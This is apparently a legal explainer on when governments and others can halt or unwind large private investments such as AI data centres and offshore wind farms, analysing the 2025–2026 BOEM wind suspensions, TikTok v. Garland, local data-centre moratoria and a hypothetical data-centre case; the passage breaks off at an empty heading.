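# Legal Limits on Halting or Unwinding Large Private Investments in Strategic Technologies

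## What stopping a large project involves

The legal limits on halting large private investments are the rules that decide whether, when and at what price someone other than the owner can stop a project such as an AI data centre, a chip plant or an offshore wind farm. These rules are spread across administrative law, planning law, competition law, the law of public contracts, company and securities law, and the constitutional protection of property, so a government can comply with one of these and still lose a challenge under another.

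Stopping a large project has become a practical question since 2025. The US government ordered developers to stop work on offshore wind farms that it had already approved. New York's governor imposed a temporary ban on building new data centres (The Regulatory Review, *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*). In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that their field was moving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) begins with that statement and studies who holds the power to stop. "Authority" here means anyone who seeks to stop a project, with or without public power.

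### Gate, hold, pause and roll-back

Everyday speech runs together four acts that the law treats differently.

A gate is a point in a project that the developer may not pass without the authority's approval. For example, a developer has no right to pour concrete until the city issues a building permit. If the city refuses, the developer can go to court, but it must show that the refusal was unlawful. The refusal usually takes no property from the developer, which had only hoped to get a permit. A gating regime is a set of rules that places gates in projects of a defined kind and specifies who decides, on what grounds and by when.

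A hold is an order not to take the next step while a decision is pending. Suppose a company has agreed to buy a chip plant, and a national security reviewer tells it not to complete the purchase until the review ends. The hold does not undo anything the company has already done. Because the pending decision is what justifies the hold, legal arguments tend to be about how long it can last, since a hold with no end date is in practice a refusal without stated reasons.

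A pause is a temporary order to stop work already under way, as when an inspector sends the crews home from a half-built wind farm. Because the developer had permission to do that work, the authority needs a power to suspend permission, which the power to grant or refuse it does not always include. The developer can also show a judge what each idle day costs, which helps when it asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that preserves the existing position until the court decides the case.

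A roll-back undoes commitments already made, by cancelling, selling or dismantling. An example is an order to sell a finished factory within six months. Because a roll-back takes away something that somebody owns or is owed, it immediately raises the question of compensation. It also affects people who never dealt with the authority, such as the bank with a mortgage on the factory.

If a project still has to pass a gate, it cannot proceed while officials do nothing, unless the statute treats silence as consent. This gives the authority time to deliberate. Once a project has its approvals, construction continues unless the authority intervenes, so it has to act first and defend its decision afterwards. A pause that lasts until the developer's loans fall through may amount to a roll-back, even if officials label it a pause, and a court may well look at the effect.

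### How a project becomes hard to stop

Developers commit to a project in stages, usually land, permits, finance, equipment orders, construction and then operation. The order varies, since a company worried about shortages may order transformers before it holds every permit. But almost everywhere, as a project advances, the developer spends more money and can recover less of it, and more people could sue if the project is stopped.

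At the start, a developer may hold only an option to buy a field. If it walks away, it loses the option fee, and the seller is the only other party with an interest. Permits add comparatively little cost, but they change the developer's legal position. At some point it acquires a vested right to finish the project under the rules in force when it applied, won approval or relied on approval, depending on the state. Opponents can also challenge the permits in court. Local activists have sued to stop data centres, arguing that officials skipped steps in the permitting procedure.

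Stopping a project affects the lenders and shareholders who financed it. Lenders take security over the site and write deadlines into the loan, so a delay of some months can put the borrower in default even if nobody has cancelled the project. Shareholders have bought their shares relying on what the company told them about its schedule. A foreign shareholder may have a further claim under an investment treaty, an agreement between states that can allow an investor from one state to take the other to arbitration.

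Equipment orders often add the most to the cost of stopping a project. A manufacturer that builds to one buyer's specification will want the full price, or a cancellation charge, if the buyer withdraws. An official order to stop construction does not by itself cancel that debt. Whether it excuses the buyer depends on the contract's terms about government action or, if it has none, on general contract law. Once construction starts, builders and their subcontractors are also owed money, and in the United States they can generally claim a lien on the property for unpaid work. Once the plant is operating, stopping it also affects its customers, its employees, the utility that built a power line to serve it and the county that has budgeted for its taxes.

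The owner's net loss rises less steadily. A finished data centre is easier to sell than a half-built one, and its operator can switch it off and on again, so stopping midway through construction may be worse for the owner than stopping a month after opening. Rolling back the data centre would not remove an AI model already trained there. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but can then run on a single cluster of only a few, and that its owner might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy.

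Barnett concludes that governments should secure the means of restraint early, while doing so imposes relatively small costs. The stages of commitment support him on cost, but they also show that the authority knows least when stopping is cheapest. A project that consists of a site and some drawings offers little evidence of harm, so an official who refuses it may be refusing something harmless. An approval gate just before the largest orders is a compromise, because by then the plans are fairly definite and most of the money is still unspent.

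### Four kinds of authority

A regulator can bind a developer without the developer's consent, but only within the wording of the statute it acts under. That statute need not mention the technology. In some US states, for example, an energy commission decides where large users of electricity may connect to the grid, so it can in effect dictate where data centres go, as The Regulatory Review notes.

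Local governments in the United States control most early approvals through zoning and building permits. The county commission of Box Elder, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data centre despite local protests, while elsewhere local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth an estimated $156 billion in 2025. That figure includes delays as well as cancellations, so it overstates what opponents stopped. Local governments get their powers from the state, which can also withdraw them. West Virginia has forbidden its counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centres "in any way".

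A government can also influence a project as a customer or funder. Thirty-eight US states offer data centres some form of tax incentive, and governments are large buyers of computing. A government can attach conditions to its money, decline to renew, or use termination for convenience, which is its right to end its own contract when the contractor is not at fault, provided it pays set costs. A developer that does not need the money can ignore the conditions. The US federal government has also used funding to put pressure on states, ordering its agencies in December 2025 to identify money they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws".

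An industry body has no public power. It can publish a standard, inspect members who let it in and expel those who misbehave. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar position at most AI laboratories today, where an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They propose three steps: publication by a single company, then a contract that gives an outsider the power to order a stop, then a law. They also observe that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised before statute made it binding. The contract step is difficult because companies that promise one another to stop have made a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors, which is the kind most suspect under competition law.

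A project usually falls under several of these authorities. Any authority whose approval is required can stop the project, but none can approve it on behalf of the others.

### How much companies have committed

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy by 30 October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same count, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. It adds that the total includes some unrelated spending, such as Meta's consumer hardware and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, but excludes existing leases and debt. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026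 Morgan Stanley counted about $3 trillion in commitments that do not yet appear on seven companies' balance sheets, on top of an estimated $770 billion in debts and leases that do. The two counts overlap, so adding them together would count some commitments twice.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is an example of a buyer with such commitments. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave an estimate for the period that ended in August 2026. Anthropic has since disclosed larger totals in the papers for its stock market listing. It put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion on 2 November, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and at $900.9 billion on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)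 reports that $70.7 billion of the later total falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest spread from 2031 to 2045. The new totals are larger partly because they cover all the company's purchase commitments and leases, while The Information counted eleven months of deals.

"Committed" covers obligations of very different strength. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reported that $213.8 billion of the 2 November total, about 24%, fell under agreements that carry termination rights or depend on unmet conditions, such as suppliers' financing, sites and regulatory approvals. Of the $69.8 billion then due within a year, only $4.3 billion, or 6%, was of that kind. Obligations become firmer as their due date approaches, as they do over the stages of a building project. Where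 a contract is conditional on an approval, an authority that refuses it may release the parties under the contract's own terms, without breach or damages.

The same contracts also determine who bears the first loss. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. If an authority stopped one of those providers from building, the provider would therefore bear the first loss. If it stopped Anthropic from using finished capacity, Anthropic would have to pay for idle machines, subject to any exceptions in the contracts. Many of Anthropic's customers could meanwhile cut their use or terminate with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

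A company can avoid some of this rigidity by renting for short periods. Anthropic took $5.0 billion of computing on short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Part of that premium presumably reflects scarcity, but a company that wants to remain easy to stop will probably still have to pay extra.

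### An invented data centre

The calculations from here on use an invented project, because counts of real commitments overlap and most of the contract terms are secret.

A hypothetical listed company is building a one-gigawatt AI data centre for $20 billion. It has spent $6 billion, owes $9 billion on signed equipment orders and has not committed the last $5 billion. It had spent $1 billion before it signed the orders. Each day of delay costs it $3 million. A foreign investor owns 20% of the company, which holds a separate $400 million government cloud contract.

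If an authority had refused approval at a gate just before the equipment orders, $1 billion would have been at risk and $19 billion would have remained free for other uses. A roll-back today puts up to $15 billion at risk, the $6 billion spent plus the $9 billion owed. The loss could be lower because suppliers may resell the machines or settle for a cancellation charge, and the land and buildings keep some value. If shareholders bore the whole $15 billion, the foreign investor would bear $3 billion of it.

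A hold on the last $5 billion is far cheaper, costing $270 million for ninety days or about $1.1 billion for a full year. Even if every dollar of the government contract were profit, the company would lose less by giving it up than by accepting a 134-day delay, so a public customer that threatens to cancel has limited leverage over the data centre.

In US law the main claims divide as follows.

| Body of law | Act it constrains | Who can sue |
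|---|---|---|
| Administrative law | A gate decision, hold, pause or roll-back by a public body that lacks the power, adequate reasons or a fair procedure | The developer; sometimes neighbours and others whom the decision harms |
| Planning law | A refusal or moratorium (a temporary ban on a whole class of projects) applied after a right has vested | The developer or landowner |
| Confidentiality and trade secret law | Disclosure of business secrets that the authority collected | The company that owns the secrets |
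| Competition law | An agreement among rivals to hold or pause | Competition agencies; customers and others whom the agreement injures |
| Public contract law | Termination of a public contract, or a change in its terms | The contractor |
| Company law | The directors' decision to accept a hold, pause or roll-back | Shareholders, usually on the company's behalf |
| Securities law | False or misleading statements to investors about a hold | Investors who traded; the securities regulator |
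| Private contract law | The company's failure to pay for what it ordered before the stop | Suppliers, builders and lenders |
| Constitutional law on takings | Seizure of property, or regulation of equivalent severity, without payment | The property owner |
| Investment treaties | Unfair treatment or uncompensated seizure of a foreign-owned stake | The foreign investor, if a treaty covers it |

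## Finding the power to stop a project and giving reasons

When a developer goes to a US court to challenge a decision to stop its project, the judge asks four questions, usually in the same order. Does a statute give the authority any power over the project? Does that power cover the specific act, for example pausing a project as well as refusing one? Did the authority follow the procedure the law requires? Are its reasons adequate? The authority has to succeed on all four, so one with ample power can still lose because it explained its decision badly.

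Judges answer the first two questions for themselves. They used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For federal agencies, the other two questions come mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under this test, the agency must have examined the relevant facts and connected them rationally to its decision, but courts do not judge whether the decision was wise. The decision fails the test if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts.

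An agency may change its position, but it must acknowledge the change, and it must explain it more fully if people have spent money relying on the old position. A judge considers only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so government lawyers cannot supply better ones later.

### The first order against Revolution Wind

Revolution Wind is a 65-turbine wind farm off Rhode Island, built by a joint venture that the Danish company Ørsted leads. On 22 August 2025 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), the part of the Interior Department that leases the federal seabed, ordered the venture to stop construction. In the order, BOEM said it was reviewing national security concerns and possible interference with other uses of the sea, but it did not accuse the venture of breaking any rule. By then the venture had installed every foundation and about 70% of the turbines, and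 had spent or committed about $5 billion.

In its *Supplemental Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Revolution Wind argued that BOEM lacked the power to pause its project. BOEM had cited a section of the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the statute that governs seabed leases, and a matching regulation. The company argued that these provisions list the factors BOEM must weigh when it makes a decision, including national security. It said that BOEM had already weighed all of them when it approved the project, and that nothing in the provisions allows BOEM to halt work afterwards.

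The company could also quote federal lawyers. They had been defending the project's permits against a group of opponents in the same court since January 2024, and had told the judge that a developer that follows the rules "should be able to rely on its permits".

Judge Royce Lamberth blocked the order on 22 September. He called it "the height of arbitrary and capricious action" (Brown, *Federal judge allows work to continue on New England offshore wind farm*). The government did not appeal within the 60 days allowed (Connecticut Public, 2025). Lamberth's reported criticism was of the reasons for the order, so it left open whether BOEM could ever have used those provisions to stop work.

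### Five suspensions on one day

On 22 December 2025, BOEM suspended work on all five offshore wind farms then under construction on the East Coast, including Revolution Wind for a second time. According to *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts*, by the law firm Jones Day, BOEM now relied on a different regulation, 30 C.F.R. § 585.417(b), for its authority to suspend a project for 90 days. BOEM also cited new classified information from the Department of Defense. According to E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*, the first order against Revolution Wind was based on concern about electromagnetic emissions from the project's cable, while the concern in the new report was that turbines could disrupt military radar.

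The new orders were legally stronger than the first in that they had a fixed term and rested on a rule about suspensions. But Dominion Energy, which is building the Virginia project, argued that the rule did not allow a free-standing order to stop work. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Department of the Interior* records that the order Dominion received was one page long and that the company had spent about $8.9 billion. Fortune (2026) puts the project's total cost at $11 billion.

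The other sums also come mostly from the developers. Vineyard Wind had spent $4.5 billion, according to WBUR (2026), and was 95% complete, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Sunrise Wind, the least advanced of the five, had 44 of 84 foundations in place, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Empire Leaseholder LLC v. Burgum* gives the spending on Empire Wind, and National Law Review's *Court Lifts Stop-Work Orders for Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects* (2026) reports its progress. Dominion's daily loss appears in a news story that Saving Seafood republished.

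| Project | Progress when BOEM suspended it | Money in the project | Loss claimed | Injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | 87% complete | Over $5 billion spent or committed | At least $1.44 million a day | 12 January 2026 |
| Empire Wind | About 60% complete | Over $4 billion spent | Likely termination if still idle on 16 January | 15 January 2026 |
| Coastal Virginia | About 80% of budget spent | $8.9 billion spent | $5 million a day | 16 January 2026 |
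| Vineyard Wind | 95% complete | $4.5 billion spent | $2 million a day | 27 January 2026 |
| Sunrise Wind | Nearly 45% complete | Over $7 billion spent or committed | Over $1 million a day | 2 February 2026 |

On these figures, the four projects that claimed a daily loss had together lost about $269 million by the time each won its injunction. They were unlikely to recover it, because the APA lets people sue the federal government for a court order but not for damages.

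### The preliminary injunction test

Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a developer that wants a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. When the government is the defendant, the last two largely merge. Judge Jamar Walker's *Order* (2026) in the Coastal Virginia case finds all four in a page and a half, "for the reasons stated from the bench". He required Dominion to post a $100 bond, which is meant to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to have been wrong.

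Companies often have difficulty showing irreparable harm. Courts usually say that lost money is not irreparable, since a later award can replace it. A company is unlikely to win such an award against the federal government, but judges differ on whether that alone is enough, and some require a threat to the survival of the business. The wind developers could show such a threat. Vineyard Wind had a specialised installation ship under contract only until 31 March, and it told the court that without an injunction by 30 January it could not finish before the ship left, which would endanger the revenue and financing of the whole project. Revolution Wind had promised to deliver power to Rhode Island by a set date. It estimated that it would lose more than $6 billion if delay led to cancellation, compared with about $130 million for a 90-day delay at $1.44 million a day.

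### What the judges found wrong

The government had cleared these projects after years of consultation with the military, and had signed agreements on how to limit interference. Jones Day reports that the courts faulted BOEM for not explaining what was new enough to justify reversing that position. BOEM had to explain what had changed, though it did not have to prove its old view wrong. Judge Brian Murphy in Massachusetts raised the same objection, according to *Judge stays feds' Vineyard Wind stop order* (Storrow, 2026). Judge Walker added that the order did not include an explanation of how building the Virginia project in particular posed a risk.

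BOEM also gave no notice. The developers pointed to notice requirements in BOEM's regulations and in their leases, and Revolution Wind and Sunrise Wind also cited a section of the APA. That section generally requires an agency to tell a licence holder in writing what is wrong, and give it a chance to put it right, before suspending the licence. It makes an exception where public health, interest or safety requires immediate action, which an agency with an urgent security problem might be able to use. But according to the National Law Review, Judge Lamberth noted that BOEM took a month to act after it received the classified report. Sunrise Wind complained that nobody at BOEM had raised a security concern, though the two had met roughly every two weeks through most of 2025.

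The government also failed to justify a complete stop. Lamberth said it had not explained why it could not do something less while it considered how to reduce the risk, according to Michigan Public (2026). At the hearing, he asked a government lawyer whether the government wanted to cost the company $1.5 million a day "while you decide what you want to do" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The stop also did not match the government's concern, which was about turning turbines. The government let Vineyard Wind's finished turbines keep turning but forbade the company to complete the rest. Law360's *Vineyard Wind 1 LLC v. United States Department of the Interior* reports that the judge in that case found this "disconnect" unexplained.

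Finally, officials' public remarks hurt the government's case. On the day of the orders, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told television interviewers that offshore wind was expensive, unreliable, dependent on foreign equipment and harmful to ocean life. Lamberth said these remarks heightened his concerns. Three days before the Revolution Wind hearing, President Trump told oil executives that his administration had not approved one windmill "and we're going to keep it that way", according to E&E News' *Revolution Wind beats Trump in court, raising hope for other frozen projects*.

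The remarks alone probably would not have invalidated the orders. The Supreme Court sets aside a decision if the official reason is plainly a pretext, as it did with a proposed census question in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). But a year earlier, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, it upheld a ban on travellers from several countries despite the president's hostile comments about Muslims, because the statute gave him broad discretion and the order had a plausible security rationale. In the wind cases, the remarks mattered because BOEM had said so little about its reasons.

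### The general halt on wind approvals

The administration also lost a case about projects that had not yet received approval. On his first day in office, President Trump told agencies to stop issuing permits, leases and other approvals for onshore and offshore wind energy while they carried out a broad review. Seventeen states sued, and on 8 December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the pause in *New York v. Trump*. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Court Vacates Wind Energy Authorization Pause* explains that the judge rejected the argument that a "pause" is not the kind of decision a court can review. She also found that the agencies had given no reasoned explanation for following the president's instruction.

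The lack of an end date weighed heavily in the ruling. Interior's formal order was for 60 days, but the halt continued long after that. *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight* (Farah and Clark, 2026) quotes Judge Patti Saris as writing that after more than ten months "no end to the Comprehensive Assessment appears to be in sight". The government appealed, then dropped the appeal without explanation in June 2026, so the judgment is final. It does not bind other courts, though another judge in the same district reached a similar result in April. According to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Blocks Trump Administration Policies Restricting Wind and Solar Permitting*, that judge granted a preliminary injunction against five other agency actions that slowed wind and solar permits.

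The states won even though the projects had no approvals yet. An agency's power to refuse a permit does not by itself allow it to stop considering applications. Local moratoria on data centres rest on different statutes, which the section on vested rights covers.

### Where the wind cases stand

The five injunctions are preliminary. Ocean Energy Resources' *5 OWFs move ahead after Trump admin misses appeal deadline* (2026) reported in April that the government had let every deadline for appealing them pass. The government's lawyers did not necessarily expect to lose, since an appeal would also have jeopardised talks in Congress on a bipartisan permitting law, as Storrow and Brugger note in *DOJ declines to appeal injunction favoring Revolution Wind* (2026).

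The government instead asked the judges in the two New York cases to wait, because its suspensions were due to expire on 22 March and BOEM might then make a new decision, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Sunrise Wind LLC v. Burgum*. Judge Carl Nichols, who had the Empire Wind case, refused on 9 March because the possible new decision was too speculative. Both sides then asked him for a final ruling and completed their main written arguments in August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no ruling as of 30 August.

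Meanwhile, the developers kept building. Vineyard Wind was complete by June, and Revolution Wind is now running at full capacity, according to Canary Media's *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational*. In practice, the injunctions gave the developers most of what they wanted without a final judgment.

The government has since tried a different method. On 9 October 2026 it asked the court to send Revolution Wind's original approval back to the Interior Department to reconsider whether it had complied with the law. WindAction's *Trump Administration asks court to let it re-evaluate Revolution Wind's COP* reports that the government made this request in the lawsuit brought by the project's opponents, where federal lawyers had earlier defended the permits. By then, all the turbines of the $6.2 billion project had been installed. Later in October the government made a similar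 request about a wind farm off Massachusetts, the fourth project it had targeted in recent months, according to ABC News' *Trump administration wants to reconsider permit for offshore wind project* (2026).

This method does not require a power to suspend, because the court would reopen the approval. But it is slower, and if Interior then revoked the approval, its reasons would have to survive the same review, after the developer had spent far more money in reliance on the old decision. The administration has avoided the courts with other developers by buying out their leases, for a total of $4 billion according to *Trump Renews Battle to Upend Offshore Wind Farms in the US* (Natter and Chediak, 2026).

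### The case for deferring on security

The government's best argument starts from *Winter*, the source of the injunction test. Environmental groups trying to protect whales had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, and the Supreme Court lifted them. The Court said judges should give great deference to military officers on what training the Navy needs. The same reasoning seems to apply to radar. Judges lack the intelligence reports and the expertise to second-guess the Department of Defense, and an approval granted in 2023 cannot require the government to ignore what its adversaries have since learned to do. In the Empire Wind case, the government cited "the rapid evolution of relevant adversary technologies". The need for secrecy would also explain why the letters said so little. Stopping construction can make sense even if the danger comes from operating the turbines, because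 every turbine added makes a later remedy more expensive.

This argument is partly right. As reported, none of the courts denied that new intelligence can justify a pause. The point about construction also carries weight for Sunrise Wind, which still had 40 foundations to install, but very little for Revolution Wind, which had seven turbines left. But BOEM did not make this distinction when it sent substantially the same order to both projects, so a court cannot defer to the agency on it.

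The argument is weaker on the remedy. An official may be an expert on whether turbines interfere with radar but fail to explain why all work must stop for 90 days. In *Winter*, Navy officers explained in sworn statements how particular restrictions would damage particular exercises. The judges in the wind cases read the classified material privately and were not persuaded. According to WorkBoat, Lamberth said that "purportedly new classified information" did not sufficiently explain a complete stop to Sunrise Wind. (The section on confidential information covers how courts handle secret evidence.) The month's delay also undermined the claim of urgency.

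Only four judges issued the five rulings, mostly orally and after a few weeks of argument, and no appeal court has reviewed them. A prompt, limited security order specific to one project might well receive the deference that BOEM did not get.

### Why the TikTok statute survived

In April 2024 Congress passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from serving the video app TikTok in the United States after 270 days unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The law was in effect a roll-back order against a business with 170 million American users. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*.

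TikTok is an unusually good comparison because the company and the security concern were much the same in 2020 and 2024, but in 2024 the government had a new statute. In 2020 President Trump ordered a ban under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings in foreign-owned property during a declared emergency. Courts blocked the ban, mainly because the act excludes personal communications and informational material. One of the judges, Carl Nichols, who later handled the Empire Wind case, also thought the Commerce Department had probably acted arbitrarily by failing to consider an obvious alternative to a complete ban.

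A statute that names its target settles the first two questions, power and coverage. It also changes the fourth question, because arbitrary-and-capricious review applies to agencies and not to Congress. The Court asked only whether the law was constitutional. It assumed that the law burdened free speech, then asked whether the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It held that preventing China from collecting Americans' data was an important interest. The government had spent years negotiating a less restrictive security agreement with TikTok and had concluded that it could not trust or verify compliance, so it could answer the question Lamberth later asked BOEM. The 270 days gave the company notice. The justices relied on the public record, not the classified evidence.

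TikTok also argued that Congress had a second, improper motive, which was to control what Americans watch. The Court replied that Congress would have passed the law because of its data concerns alone. An agency can expect less leniency if its minister has recently given the public reasons other than the official ones.

The better record probably helped as well as the statute, and their effects cannot be separated in this comparison. A statute is also slow. More than four years passed between the first order and the Supreme Court's decision, and President Trump then postponed enforcement several times until a new joint venture took over the US business in January 2026. A company named in a law can also challenge it as a bill of attainder, a punishment imposed by legislation without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. A lower court rejected TikTok's claim because it saw the forced sale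 as prevention rather than punishment.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives British ministers a standing power to block or unwind acquisitions on security grounds. They used it to make the investment company LetterOne, which had Russian shareholders, sell a regional broadband business called Upp. LetterOne challenged the order, arguing among other things that a lesser measure would have been enough, but the High Court ruled against it in 2024. The judge gave considerable weight to the government's view of the risk. The Act expressly allows ministers to reverse a deal and sets out a procedure for doing so, which left LetterOne much less to dispute.

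### Acting without a clear statute

The APA does not apply to presidents, so a president might try to avoid it by giving the order personally, but the order would still need a legal basis. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman told his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He had a strong reason, because steel was essential to the war, but the government did not claim that any statute authorised the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, less than two months after the order.

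Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard guide on presidential power. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered giving the government such a power in 1947 and decided against it. An official's power to stop a data centre therefore depends partly on whether Congress has recently considered granting that power and decided not to.

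In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the president did have a statute to cite. President Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports under IEEPA, which allows the president to "regulate" importation in an emergency. On 20 February the Supreme Court held, again by six to three, that "regulate" does not include a power to impose tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly to delegate a power of such economic importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

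The decision still leaves a president some power to stop projects, because the Court did not remove IEEPA's authority to "prevent or prohibit" transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. A president could probably use it to block a hostile state's purchase of a data centre. Halting an American company's construction because a foreign investor owns 20% of its shares, as in the invented project, would be a much bolder step. After *Learning Resources*, a court would examine closely whether the statute's words allow that. A security threat from the company's own AI models would fit those words poorly, since IEEPA requires a threat with a substantial foreign source.

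### A 90-day pause at the invented data centre

Suppose a federal agency orders all work at the hypothetical data centre to stop for 90 days, in a one-page letter that cites national security. The pause would cost $270 million, the same as the 90-day hold in the earlier calculation.

The company's case for irreparable harm is weaker than it might expect. The sum is large, but it is 1.35% of a $20 billion project, while Vineyard Wind's 90 days would have cost $180 million, or 4% of what it had spent. If the company shows the judge only the daily cost, it may lose on this point. It also needs to show a date on which something irreversible happens, like the departure of Vineyard Wind's ship. A loan that goes into default after 60 days without construction would be enough, because the $15 billion already spent or owed would then be at risk.

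If the company has such a date, the first part of the test probably decides the case, and a letter like BOEM's would probably fail it. The wind developers waited 21 to 42 days for their injunctions. At $3 million a day, the data centre would lose $63 million to $126 million over the same period, with no obvious way to recover the money.

The agency would do better to start by identifying the harm it fears. If the danger lies in the AI models that the company would train at the site, it arises only when the machines run. An order not to switch them on until the review ends would cost the company nothing as long as construction has more than 90 days to go. If the agency stops construction instead, it has to explain why the less costly order would not be enough. Its most convincing answer is that the company would use the time to commit its last $5 billion, which would make any later stop more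 expensive. That would justify pausing new commitments, but not stopping crews from installing equipment that the company has already bought.

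## Stopping a project before its rights vest

When BOEM stopped the offshore wind farms, their developers already held the approvals they needed. A local government that acts while a developer is still asking for permission has much less to justify. In planning law, the dividing line is when the developer's right vests. A vested right protects only against new rules, so an inspector can still stop work that breaches the permit.

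### Three tests for vesting

Each state decides when a developer's rights vest. Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development, Legal Challenges Are Likely*, a law firm's note to clients, describes three main tests. Under the application test, rights vest when the developer files a complete permit application. Washington State uses this test, and the Ohio Supreme Court adopted a version of it in *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960). Under the permit test, rights vest when the authority issues the permit. Under the reliance test, which New York uses, rights vest only after the developer has obtained an approval and spent substantial sums in good faith because of it. A developer that rushes to pour foundations because it has heard that a ban is coming may not meet the good-faith requirement.

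The application test sets a clear date, but it encourages developers to file early, even for projects they may never build. The reliance test protects only developers with something to lose, but neither side can know in advance how much spending is enough. It also disadvantages data centre developers, who, as Vorys points out, spend heavily on land, power connections and engineering well before construction. Money spent before the approval generally does not count, because the developer cannot have relied on an approval it did not have.

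Some states add protection by statute. Under North Carolina's "permit choice" law, if the rules change while an application is pending, the applicant can choose which version applies.

### Where local governments get the power to pause

Cities and counties have only the powers their state gives them, so a moratorium can be invalid even if no developer's rights have vested. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* cites a count of at least one hundred US communities that have adopted data centre moratoria. Statutes in New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota expressly allow local moratoria, in Minnesota for up to a year. Elsewhere, local governments rely on their general "police power" to protect health, safety and welfare. Louisiana courts and New York's attorney general have accepted that this power covers moratoria.

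Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that the power to enact zoning does not necessarily include the power to suspend it. Revolution Wind made much the same argument against BOEM.

A local government that has the power to impose a moratorium must normally find that it needs the time to study the problem or finish new rules, set a definite end date, and apply the pause without discrimination. State statutes often set a maximum of one year. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a pause of 100 days, while Harvey County, Kansas, adopted one that runs to the end of 2028. Columbia Law School recommends short moratoria that exempt pending applications and allow for hardship. These precautions also make a court less likely to find a taking (the section on paying for a roll-back covers the test for temporary bans).

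### Two moratoria that failed regardless of vesting

In May 2026 the commissioners of Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 to ban new data centres from the county's unincorporated land for up to a year. The developer RCM Hill, which held rights to buy 800 acres there, sued in federal court for $100 million. With only purchase rights, it would have struggled to show a vested right under any of the three tests, but it had a better argument. The National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026) explains that Texas counties can act only where a statute or the state constitution allows it, and that the company mainly argued that neither allowed a moratorium on development.

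The commissioners unanimously rescinded the ban two weeks after adopting it, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). They replaced it with a checklist for developers, which the head of the county government thought was on firmer legal ground. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that the company then dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. The threat of a judgment a thousand times that amount was enough to end the ban. No judge ruled on the county's powers, so other Texas counties still don't know whether they can adopt a similar ban.

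Imperial County, California, relied on a state statute to freeze new data centres while it studied their effects. The statute lets a county adopt an emergency moratorium without the usual procedure, at first for 45 days, if there is a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. The developer of what would be the state's largest data centre argued that residents' opposition did not prove such a threat. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports that a court struck down the freeze in September because the county had not provided enough evidence of a threat.

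Even after the ruling, the project must go through an environmental review before the developer can build, and the county is working on a new moratorium that addresses the court's concerns. Emergency powers differ from state to state. Ypsilanti, Michigan, justified a 60-day emergency moratorium by saying that its staff needed time to study the issues. That reason would probably not be enough in California.

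### When an application counts

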